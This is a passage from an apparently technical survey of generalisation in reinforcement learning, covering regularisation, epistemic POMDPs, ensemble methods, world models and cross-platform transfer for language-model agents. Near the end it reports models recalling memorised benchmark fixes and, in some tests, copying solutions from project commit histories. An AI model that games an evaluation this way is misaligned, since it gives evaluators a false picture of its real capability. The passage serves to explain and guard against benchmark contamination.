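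They also froze the image-processing part of each trained network and trained new output layers for a million steps. In BigFish, the new policy scored 22.67 with features from a paired policy and 0.19 with features from an ordinary one, so distillation had changed what the network extracts from the image. With a different training algorithm, distillation raised the return in three of four games. In the fourth, FruitBot, the return fell from 2.28 to 1.13, a difference within the variation between runs.

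Xie and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the population return that improves when the policy is less sensitive to irrelevant features. They assume that all levels are the same game drawn in different styles, and that each picture reveals the full state. The bound therefore does not cover the tunnel game, where levels differ in the position of a hidden pit.

### Choosing the strength

The theory doesn't provide a usable penalty weight, so the developer has to find one by training policies at several strengths, including zero, and keeping the policy with the highest return on the validation environments. Strengths that differ by factors of ten, as in the search for DESPOT's λ, cover a wide range in few runs. The validation score should be the return without the penalty, measured with dropout and image alterations switched off.

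If regularisation is too strong, training and validation returns both fall. In the tag example with four environments per tag, raising λ from 0.15 to 2 lowers the training return from 0.91 to 0.75 and the population return from 0.86 to 0.69. The gap at λ = 2 is about the same as with no penalty, so a developer who looked only at the gap would not notice that both returns had fallen. An even stronger penalty would bring the policy's return close to the random floor.

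High entropy, meaning a broad spread of action probabilities, is weaker evidence of too much regularisation. Keshari points out that only 4 to 11 of Procgen's 15 actions have different effects in any one game. Between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from choosing among actions that do the same thing. Keshari's entropy cut-offs flagged the policies in six of eight games as possibly undertrained, including Miner, where the policies did far better than random play.

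The best penalty strength also depends on the amount of data. When Arumugam and colleagues forced their planner to act at random some of the time, an intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and that amount fell as the model's data grew from 5 to 50 trajectories. A developer who adds environments should therefore retune the penalty. Going from one to four environments per tag raises the population return from 0.66 to 0.78 if λ stays at 0.5, but to 0.86 if the developer lowers λ to 0.15.

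## Training policies to act well when they are unsure

A penalty on confident actions is equally strong in familiar and unfamiliar situations. A better policy would act decisively where training has established what to do and hedge where it has not. Ghosh and colleagues argue that learning to do this is a problem of partial observability, even in games where the screen shows the whole state.

### A map the robot cannot read

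In their example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo.

The robot can learn to read every map in the training set perfectly. If finding the otters earns 1, following the map has an empirical return of 1 and peeking has 0.95, so the empirical maximiser follows the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, its population return is 0.8, 0.15 less than it would get by peeking.

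The choice resembles the one between guessing and looking in the tag example, except that the tag had nothing to do with the prize. Here the map contains everything the robot needs, and a robot trained on enough zoos would be right to follow it. This robot lacks the rule for reading maps because its small training set does not determine that rule. In a new zoo, the otters' position is therefore hidden from the robot in practice, even though the map shows it.

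### The epistemic POMDP

Let D be the training data and let W be one possible account of how every environment behaves, including those outside the training set. In the zoo example, each W is a different rule for reading maps, and many rules fit the training maps equally well. Ghosh and colleagues start with a prior distribution over W and update it on D to get a posterior.

The posterior defines a POMDP called the epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means concerning knowledge). It has the same form as the large POMDP built from the prior P, but the only hidden part is W, which is drawn from the posterior at the start of each episode. If the original distribution over accounts was right, a policy's expected return on new environments, given D, equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. The policy that solves this POMDP therefore has the highest expected return on new environments that can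 be achieved with that training set.

Someone who knew P exactly would know how maps relate to enclosures and would earn 1 in every new zoo, so the Bayes-optimal policy, as we use the term, follows the map. A robot that has seen only N zoos may be unsure how to read a new map. If the data leave it with an 80% chance of reading the map correctly, its best choice is to peek, and its remaining regret of 0.05 comes from having seen too few zoos. Ghosh and colleagues instead call peeking Bayes-optimal, because they average over the posterior. More training zoos narrow the posterior without changing P.

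A policy that is optimal in most of the environments that fit the data can still have a poor average return. Suppose the posterior gives 99% probability to environments where an action earns 1 per step and 1% to environments where it loses 199 per step, while doing nothing always earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal with probability 0.99, but its average return is −1 per step. Choosing between the two options with equal probability does better, with an average return of −0.5 per step.

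### Guessing until the answer is right

This kind of overconfidence is especially harmful when a policy makes repeated attempts. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' tasks, the policy guesses the label of a picture of a piece of clothing, and the picture stays the same throughout the episode. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends after a correct guess or 20 attempts.

Suppose the training data leave three possible labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy with memory can try them in that order without repeating any. It makes no wrong guesses 60% of the time, one 30% of the time and two 10% of the time, so its expected return is −0.5.

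A memoryless policy sees the same picture at every attempt and has to use the same probabilities each time. If it chooses label y with probability q(y) and y is correct, it makes 1/q(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average. Its expected return is therefore

−Σ p(y) · (1/q(y) − 1),

where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. The best choice makes q(y) proportional to the square root of p(y), which gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

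| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Try the labels in order, dropping each wrong one | −0.5 |
| Guess in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | −1.68 |
| Guess in proportion to the probabilities | −2 |
| Guess uniformly | −2 |
| Repeat the most likely label for all 20 attempts | −8 |

The figures for the random policies ignore the limit of 20 attempts. A policy that repeats its first guess would need 97.5% accuracy to match elimination at 60% accuracy. If the episode ended after one guess, as in ordinary image classification, the most likely label would be the best choice.

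As in the tunnel game with bushes, training return does not determine what a policy does after a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues trained deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 10,000 pictures, and it learned to repeat its guess. Two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked by elimination, had the same training performance but did better on new pictures.

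A policy that fails to adapt can become exponentially less likely to succeed as the task gets longer. *ECHO* (2026) proves that for every d, there is a d-step task in which a policy that uses its belief always succeeds, while any policy that ignores it succeeds with probability at most 2^(1−d), or about 0.2% for ten steps.

### LEEP: four linked policies

Nobody can compute the posterior for a game played from images, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their method, LEEP, samples four sets of levels from the training levels with replacement, so each set repeats some levels and leaves others out. For example, 200 draws from 200 levels give about 127 distinct levels. LEEP trains a separate policy on each set.

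LEEP then combines the four policies. For each action it takes the highest probability that any of them assigns, and rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1. The combined policy therefore still tries any action that at least one policy favours. Suppose three policies are certain that the character should go left and one is certain that it should go right. Both actions have a highest probability of 1, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. Averaging would have given 75% and 25%.

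Each policy maximises its own return minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and those of the combined policy. In the example, every policy pays a penalty of 0.69α at that step. The penalty is zero where all four agree and can never exceed 1.39α, the value when each is certain of a different action. On new levels, the combined policy acts. (In the ensemble of Bertran and colleagues, by contrast, the combined policy also played the training episodes.)

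Ghosh and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this objective finds the best policy for an epistemic POMDP in which the four sets are the possible worlds. That guarantee offers little protection against overfitting, because a policy's average return over the four sets is a reweighted average over the training levels, and a policy that has memorised all the levels is optimal for every set. The proof also needs a much heavier penalty than LEEP uses. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires a weight of about 3,500 on the square root of the divergence, whereas LEEP puts a weight of 1 on the divergence itself. LEEP's practical benefit more likely arises because networks trained on different levels tend to favour different actions on unfamiliar screens, which makes the combined policy act more randomly.

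Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with a standard algorithm, PPO with an entropy bonus, on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found a large gap. With 200 training levels, LEEP had clearly higher returns on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same return in BigFish with less variation between runs. Its gap was smaller in all four games, and its four policies together used no more game steps than the single PPO policy. With only 50 Maze levels, LEEP avoided a decline seen in PPO, whose return on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the initial random policy.

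They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty beat PPO in Maze but did worse than LEEP, and so did a version that averaged the policies instead of taking the maximum. Distral, a multi-task learning method with a similar penalty, sped up training but did not bring the same improvement on new levels.

The benefit has not carried over to most other games. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 Procgen games, and LEEP scored higher on new levels in only three: Maze, Heist and BigFish. In Miner it scored 1.1 on new levels, against 7.8 for PPO. Its training score there was only 1.9, against 11.3 for PPO, so LEEP had failed to learn even the training levels.

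### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with an entropy bonus can do barely better than random play, whereas Tamar and colleagues prove that a penalty on confident actions guarantees generalisation. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how strong the penalty is and how it changes as data accumulate.

The proof by Ghosh and colleagues uses a game with a long series of left-or-right choices. In a version with 20 choices, the prize lies behind either twenty lefts or twenty rights, with equal chance, and any other sequence sends the player back to the start. The policy sees its position but has no memory of earlier passes. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first choice and then repeats that choice, so it finds the prize on half of its passes. A policy that takes its less likely action at least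 10% of the time at every position succeeds on at most 6.8% of passes.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the coin-flipping policy has an expected return of 0.69. Always going left earns 0.41, because it fails completely if the prize is on the right. The policy with 10% randomness everywhere earns at most 0.23. The best policy is random at one position and deterministic at the others it visits, so no single level of randomness can reproduce it. For any fixed amount of randomness, however small, the policy's advantage over random play becomes negligible compared with the best policy's when the series of choices is long enough.

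Tamar and colleagues fix the environments and the episode length T first, then let the penalty weight λ shrink as the number of training environments grows. Their bound on the regret includes the term 2λT, which accounts for the return lost to the penalty. For the game above, cut off after 100 steps, this term is 10 when λ is 0.05. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the theorem does not rule out complete failure by the penalised policy. When λ is 0.0005, the term is 0.1, but it then takes far more training environments to make the rest of the bound small.

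Their theorem also requires either a finite set of environments or a limit on how much more likely any history can be in one environment than in another. The game with two prize positions meets the first condition. The zoos meet neither, because there are infinitely many of them and each has its own map. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who adds an entropy bonus to the zookeeper's training. The bonus also makes the robot no more cautious with a confusing map than with a clear one.

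Tamar and colleagues' theorem also covers policies with memory, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' counterexample concerns memoryless ones. In the same game, a policy with memory can go left on the first pass and right on the second, which earns a return of 0.74 without randomness.

An entropy bonus can give the right amount of randomness. Ghosh and colleagues show that in the guessing task, it produces exactly the square-root policy if the estimated reward for each label is half the logarithm of the label's probability, up to a constant. This may partly explain why Cobbe and colleagues found that a larger bonus helped on CoinRun. But ordinary training has no step that sets the reward estimates to match what the policy has yet to learn.

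### Exploring when the ensemble disagrees

Random actions are a slow way to search a maze. ExpGen, a method from Zisselman and colleagues, instead trains a separate policy to explore, and uses it on new levels when an ensemble of reward-seeking policies disagrees.

At each step, the exploring policy gets a reward that grows with the distance between the current screen and the most similar earlier screen in the episode, so it learns to keep visiting new places. Exploration transferred much better than collecting the game's own rewards. After training on 200 Maze levels, the gap was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a policy trained on the game's own rewards. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5%. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because the exploring policy learns nothing about where the rewards are.

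The exploring policy needs memory to know where it has been, yet memory made the reward-seeking policies overfit more. In a separate test, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the goal of 128 training mazes, so a policy could recognise a maze only by remembering what it had bumped into. A recurrent policy trained on the ordinary reward solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as random play on new ones. How a policy learns to use its memory evidently depends on the reward it trains on.

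On a new level, ExpGen gets an action from each of ten memoryless policies. If enough of the actions match, it takes that action. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a random number of steps, which stops it from moving back and forth between two positions. The table gives average scores on new levels after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, included for comparison, separates the actor from the critic and trains the network to rely less on irrelevant features.

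| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Exploration helps most in Maze and Heist, where the route differs between levels and a wrong turn only wastes time. In BigFish, levels differ more in appearance, and removing irrelevant features helps far more than exploring. Neither approach does well in Dodgeball. Exploration would be a bad response to uncertainty when a wrong action can do lasting damage, and Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a check that the ensemble rates an action as safe.

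### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only recorded data, so it is uncertain about every action missing from that data. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) treats this problem as an epistemic POMDP and uses learned models to plan at test time. Most offline methods instead penalise unfamiliar actions.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a machine with two levers. The recordings cover only one lever, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. A policy with a heavy enough penalty on unfamiliar actions always pulls that lever and earns about 50 in 100 pulls. A policy trained on many plausible versions of the other lever tries it briefly, then commits to whichever is better. If it needs ten pulls to decide, it earns on average 3 less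 than the penalised policy when the other lever gives a reward 20% of the time, and 30 more when it does so 80% of the time.

The full method, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of world models on the recordings. Each imagined episode uses one model from the ensemble, and the policy has to infer that model's behaviour from the history. An imagined episode stops when the models' predictions of what comes next differ too much.

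Without a penalty on unfamiliar actions, the critic tends to overestimate their value. Long imagined episodes reduce this error because the critic's estimate enters only at the end, discounted by γ^H after H steps. With γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY typically used imagined episodes of 64 to 512 steps, and versions with short episodes failed. Over 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it beat the best previous result on seven. It did best on data recorded from poor policies, which probably lack the best actions. Each dataset comes from a single environment, so these results show how well a policy copes with gaps in its data about one robot, not how well it generalises to other robots.

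### Inferring the environment from the history

A policy can also use its first steps in a new environment to find out which kind of environment it is in. VariBAD does this with a belief computed from the history. *MAMBA* (Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2024) gets better results by adapting DreamerV3, a method that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined episodes. The policy plays several episodes in a row in the same task. DreamerV3 normally trains on short excerpts, which can leave out the moment the policy discovered the goal, so MAMBA processes the whole history from the first step.

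On 1,000 held-out tasks in which a robot arm searches for a hidden goal, MAMBA averaged a return of 655.5, against 552.0 for DreamerV3 and 473.7 for VariBAD. It needed about 10 million training steps, compared with VariBAD's 150 million. The relative difference in return was larger when the policy had to find six goals in six successive rooms: MAMBA scored 94.5, DreamerV3 69.5 and VariBAD −11.0. MAMBA learned better policies, but we can't tell from these returns whether that was because it overfitted less or because it was easier to optimise.

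Structure can also reduce the number of training tasks a policy needs, as in the six-room example. In the earlier density-estimation bound of Rimon, Tamar and Adler, the six goal positions count as six parameters, so halving the bound takes about 2^8 = 256 times as many tasks. If the goals are independent, a developer can estimate the distribution for each room separately. MAMBA's theorem then gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the number of rooms, and halving it takes about 8 times as many tasks.

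Röder and colleagues add a separate network to DreamerV3 for inferring hidden physical properties. The network summarises a short window of recent observations and actions in a few numbers, which are trained to help predict the next observation. In one task, a robot swings a ball on a string into a cup, and both gravity and string length vary. When these stayed within the training range, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Outside it, the new method scored 0.372, 87.9% more than DreamerV3 trained with domain randomisation. With only images as input, it scored 0.273, an improvement of 96.4%. On a walking robot observed through state measurements, the improvement outside the training range was only 4.0%.

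The large percentages therefore come from environments that the training distribution never produces, and even there the ball task remained mostly unsolved. Within the training range, ordinary domain randomisation was about as good. Röder and colleagues also prove that a short window can reveal the hidden properties, but the proof assumes the policy explores enough for different environments to produce visibly different results.

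Adaptation through a world model also depends on whether the model's predictions hold in the new environment. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained world models in one room of a grid world and tested them, without further training, in three others with the same rules of movement. When the models received the agent's coordinates, their prediction errors rose in the new rooms. The errors also rose when the researchers only moved the original room to new coordinates. Models that received distances to the nearest obstacles were much more stable. The experiment used a single training room and measured prediction error rather than return. Still, it suggests testing such a model before relying on it, by shifting or rotating a familiar environment in a way that should not matter and checking whether the predictions get worse.

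## Language-model agents trained on a fixed stock of tasks

A language model can act as an agent if a program carries out the commands it writes, such as a web search or an edit to a file, and returns the results as text. Developers start with a model pretrained to predict text in a large collection of web pages, books and code, then train it by reinforcement learning on a stock of tasks that a program can score. The stock is finite, so the model can overfit to it, as policies do to game levels.

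In a typical coding task, the model receives a description of a bug and access to a repository, the files that make up a software project. It opens files, edits them and runs programs. At the end, tests it has never seen determine whether the reward is 1 or 0. The task is a POMDP, and so a single environment in our sense. Its state includes every file and the tests, but the model observes only the output of its own commands. It can open a file to see what it contains, but it has to guess what the tests check.

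The history is the transcript of the episode so far. The model receives this transcript again before each action, so the model has memory by default. It hardly needs memory to recognise a training task, because the wording of the task description identifies the task from the start, like the tag in the earlier example.

In Procgen, the level generator defines the prior. For a coding agent, the prior would be the distribution of future users' requests, which nobody can write down or sample from in advance. Developers instead collect available tasks that can be scored automatically. For example, the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, all come from 12 open-source Python repositories (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Randomly splitting such a stock into training and test tasks measures the gap for tasks collected in the same way, which may be quite unlike the tasks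 that users bring.

### More tasks or more platforms

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of enlarging the stock of tasks. It uses "environment" for a set of computer-executable rules that determine which actions are available, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. We have been using "environment" for a task together with its rules, so we will call the set of rules a platform. For example, a simulated online shop is a platform, and buying a blue kettle for under $30 is a task on it.

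Task scaling adds tasks on the same platform, while environment scaling adds platforms with different rules. Let U(π, E) be the average return of policy π over the tasks on platform E. Task scaling on a platform E₀ maximises

U(π, E₀),

while environment scaling maximises

E[U(π, E)], with E drawn from a distribution over platforms.

In the full version, the agent can also learn on each platform for a fixed number of steps before its return counts, and training optimises the learning rule along with the policy.

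Our earlier formula for sampling error shows why the difference matters. Suppose a policy's average return has a standard deviation of 0.2 across platforms, and its return has a standard deviation of 0.4 across tasks on the same platform. If a developer has 4,000 tasks on one platform, the empirical return typically differs from the population return over all platforms by 0.20. If the 4,000 tasks are instead spread evenly over 20 platforms, the typical error is about 0.045.

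Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch between platforms as the average absolute difference between U(π, E) and U(π, E₀). If a policy scores 0.6 on its training platform, 0.9 on a second platform and 0.3 on a third, its average score on the other two is also 0.6, which hides the failure on the third, but the average absolute difference is 0.3. This measure doesn't isolate overfitting, because even the Bayes-optimal policy scores lower on a platform with harder tasks.

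Two programs count as the same platform for the agent, even if their code differs, when no policy a tester might use can tell them apart from their observations and feedback. Zhang and colleagues also accept that adding tasks may be enough when an agent will always work under the same rules. They argue for adding platforms when an agent will face new rules, but offer no experiments of their own to support this.

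### Training on one platform and testing on five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how well training on one platform transfers to others. They trained open Qwen2.5 models with about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one platform at a time, then tested each trained model on all five. The platforms were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; ALFWorld, a household described in text; and BabyAI, a grid world.

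The table shows how the larger model's scores changed, in points out of 100.

| Training platform | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

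On the training platform (in bold), the average gain was 41.5 points for the larger model and 50.7 for the smaller one. On the other platforms, it was only 3.44 and 3.32 points, respectively. Across both models, 12 of the 40 scores on those other platforms fell. With 90 to 400 test tasks per platform, changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

The gains in bold are a form of generalisation, because the test tasks are separate from the training tasks. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. In TextCraft, training on 235 easier tasks raised its score across all test tasks from 33.6 to 76.4, and training on the full set of 444 raised it to 80.9. Procgen policies needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. The language model probably needs fewer tasks because it can already read the instructions and knows something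 about crafting.

Skills transferred best between platforms that require similar behaviour. For example, the model tended to paste a whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar before training, but searched for the key details after training on SearchQA.

The largest loss, from BabyAI to WebShop, shows how a policy can come to rely on something present in every training task. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, but WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues concluded that the model learned to depend on BabyAI's list. Training return on BabyAI could not reveal this dependence because the list was always there.

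Models trained on several platforms did well on those platforms. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft and lost almost nothing on WebShop. But training on a second platform added little to performance on platforms the model hadn't trained on. Across the scores Xi and colleagues give for all 20 ordered pairs of training platforms, the average gain on the three platforms outside each pair is 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training on one platform. Two platforms are a very small sample, so this doesn't rule out larger gains from training on dozens or hundreds.

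### Which training platform costs least elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, asked which platforms a developer should train on when the eventual use is unknown. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on one of four platforms for 150 steps and tested it on the others. The platforms were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory).

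The original model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly have fallen. For the main comparison, Liu and colleagues therefore first trained it to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then applied reinforcement learning, after which all twelve scores on other platforms were lower.

| Training platform | Gain on that platform | Average loss on the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per episode |
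|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

(Each average leaves out a different platform, so small differences between them mean little. Failed episodes count as 50 steps.)

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to SciWorld and Sokoban requiring the model to read a lot at each step and plan far ahead. Realism seemed to matter less, since Sokoban is the most abstract of the four platforms. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative, and four platforms are too few to establish the pattern.

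The amount learned in training could also explain the differences in loss, because SciWorld had both the smallest gain and the smallest loss. With longer training, Sokoban's own gain reached 68.4 points, more than ALFWorld's, but its average loss was 4.7, still less than ALFWorld's 6.7. When SciWorld's gain doubled to 41.8, however, its loss nearly doubled too, to 4.0. Both the choice of platform and the extent of training therefore appear to matter.

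An experiment that changed the observations gives stronger evidence than the ranking. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the observations in half of the training episodes. This is the text equivalent of image augmentation. Of 15 scores on other platforms, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same, with an average improvement of 2.8 points. Too much irrelevant text made the training tasks hard to learn.

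Writing out step-by-step reasoning before each action also helped preserve performance on other platforms. A model trained on ALFWorld with reasoning solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while one trained without it solved 1.0%. In a version that skipped the imitation stage, the model without reasoning did slightly better on ALFWorld, 77% against 73%, so a developer looking only at the training platform would have chosen the wrong one. On Sokoban, however, models without reasoning did better in three of five comparisons.

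When agents were trained on one platform, the imitation stage reduced the drop in score on other platforms it had covered, but increased the drop on Sokoban, which was not in the imitation data. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without the imitation stage, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. Training on WebShop left the Sokoban score almost unchanged without the imitation stage, but lowered it from 14.1% to 9.0% with it.

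### Four kinds of coding problem

The previous two studies changed which platform a model trained on. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of training problems fixed and spread them over more kinds. A larger language model wrote the problems. Depending on the kind, the model being trained writes a function that fits a description and some examples, predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

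One model trained on 20,000 function-writing problems, and another on 5,000 problems of each kind. The model trained on the mixed set did better on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither model had trained for. On new coding problems, the mixed-set model was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt, but it solved more problems at least once in ten attempts.

Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the 20,000 mixed problems with 25,000 real problems from programming contests. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the smaller, mixed set again gave better results in mathematics and over ten attempts at new coding problems. The two sets differ in source as well as variety, so the comparison between two synthetic sets is better evidence that variety helps.

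Adding more real problems of the same kind helped little, as performance levelled off early whether the model trained on 25,000 or 81,000 contest problems. One reason may be that, at any given point in training, the model learns nothing from many of the problems. The training algorithm in all three studies, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, usually eight, and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt scores above the average, so there is nothing to reinforce. This happens in less than 1% of groups for a problem the model solves half the time, but in 43% for one it solves 90% of the time.

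This is consistent with another of their experiments, in which problems of medium difficulty best balanced fast learning with performance on new problems. Easy problems brought quick gains that did not carry over well to harder ones, and on hard problems the model rarely received any reward. The model can therefore be learning from fewer tasks than the stock contains.

### When the test tasks are in the pretraining text

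Splitting the stock keeps the test tasks out of reinforcement learning, but not necessarily out of the pretraining text. If that text contained a test task and its solution, the model may be able to reproduce the solution. The policy then depends on the test set, so its average score on those tasks is no longer an unbiased estimate of J.

Suppose a model would solve 60% of new tasks, but it has memorised the solutions to 20% of the test tasks and solves all of those. Its test score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. If it scores 0.70 on its training tasks, the measured gap is 0.02 instead of 0.10. Adding more test tasks from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

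OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and announced in February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination of this kind as one of two reasons. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

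A model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning may not recall it during normal work. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to the scores, but it did find a case where a model used such knowledge while working on a task. The tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name.

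The other reason was faulty tests, which make this kind of knowledge more useful. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required unstated details or checked for features missing from the task description. These roughly 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so in that case further progress could have come largely from remembering the answers.

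OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had found fewer and milder cases. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its own review found that roughly 30% of the tasks were flawed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

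A developer can close the leak that lets an agent copy from the commit history during the test. Epoch AI does this by deleting all history after the date of the bug report and blocking network access. Neither step removes what a model learned in pretraining. Brand and Denain, in a review for Epoch AI, rate the contamination risk of SWE-bench Verified as high.

Tasks that experts write privately avoid the problem as long as they stay private, but they are expensive. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. If the cleaner tasks were equally hard, the second score in the example above would be about 0.60, and the 0.08 difference between the two scores would estimate the effect of contamination. The randomly rewritten repositories described earlier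 are another check, though a model may still recognise the bug.

### From small models to the strongest ones

The three training studies relied mainly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Sancaktar and colleagues found that adding synthetic problems also helped a 32-billion-parameter model, but they tested the mix of four kinds of problem only on 8-billion-parameter models. The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, and a model that already solves 95% of a platform's tasks cannot gain 50 points there, so the sizes of the gains and losses are unlikely to carry over.

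Even within Xi and colleagues' study, training on the same platform sometimes helped one model and hurt the other. Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score by 18.3 points but raised the smaller model's by 13.1. Training on TextCraft raised the larger model's average on other platforms by 6.65 points but slightly lowered the smaller model's. Transfer results from small models are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a large model's training platforms.

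Models of both sizes gained much more on the training platform, and the sampling argument behind this doesn't depend on model size. A stronger model may still lose less on a new platform, because its pretraining may have included something similar or it may be better at inferring unfamiliar rules from the history. To measure this, a developer would have to hold out entire platforms as well as individual tasks, and repeat the test with that model. The evidence of contamination requires less extrapolation, since OpenAI found it in commercial models from three leading companies.
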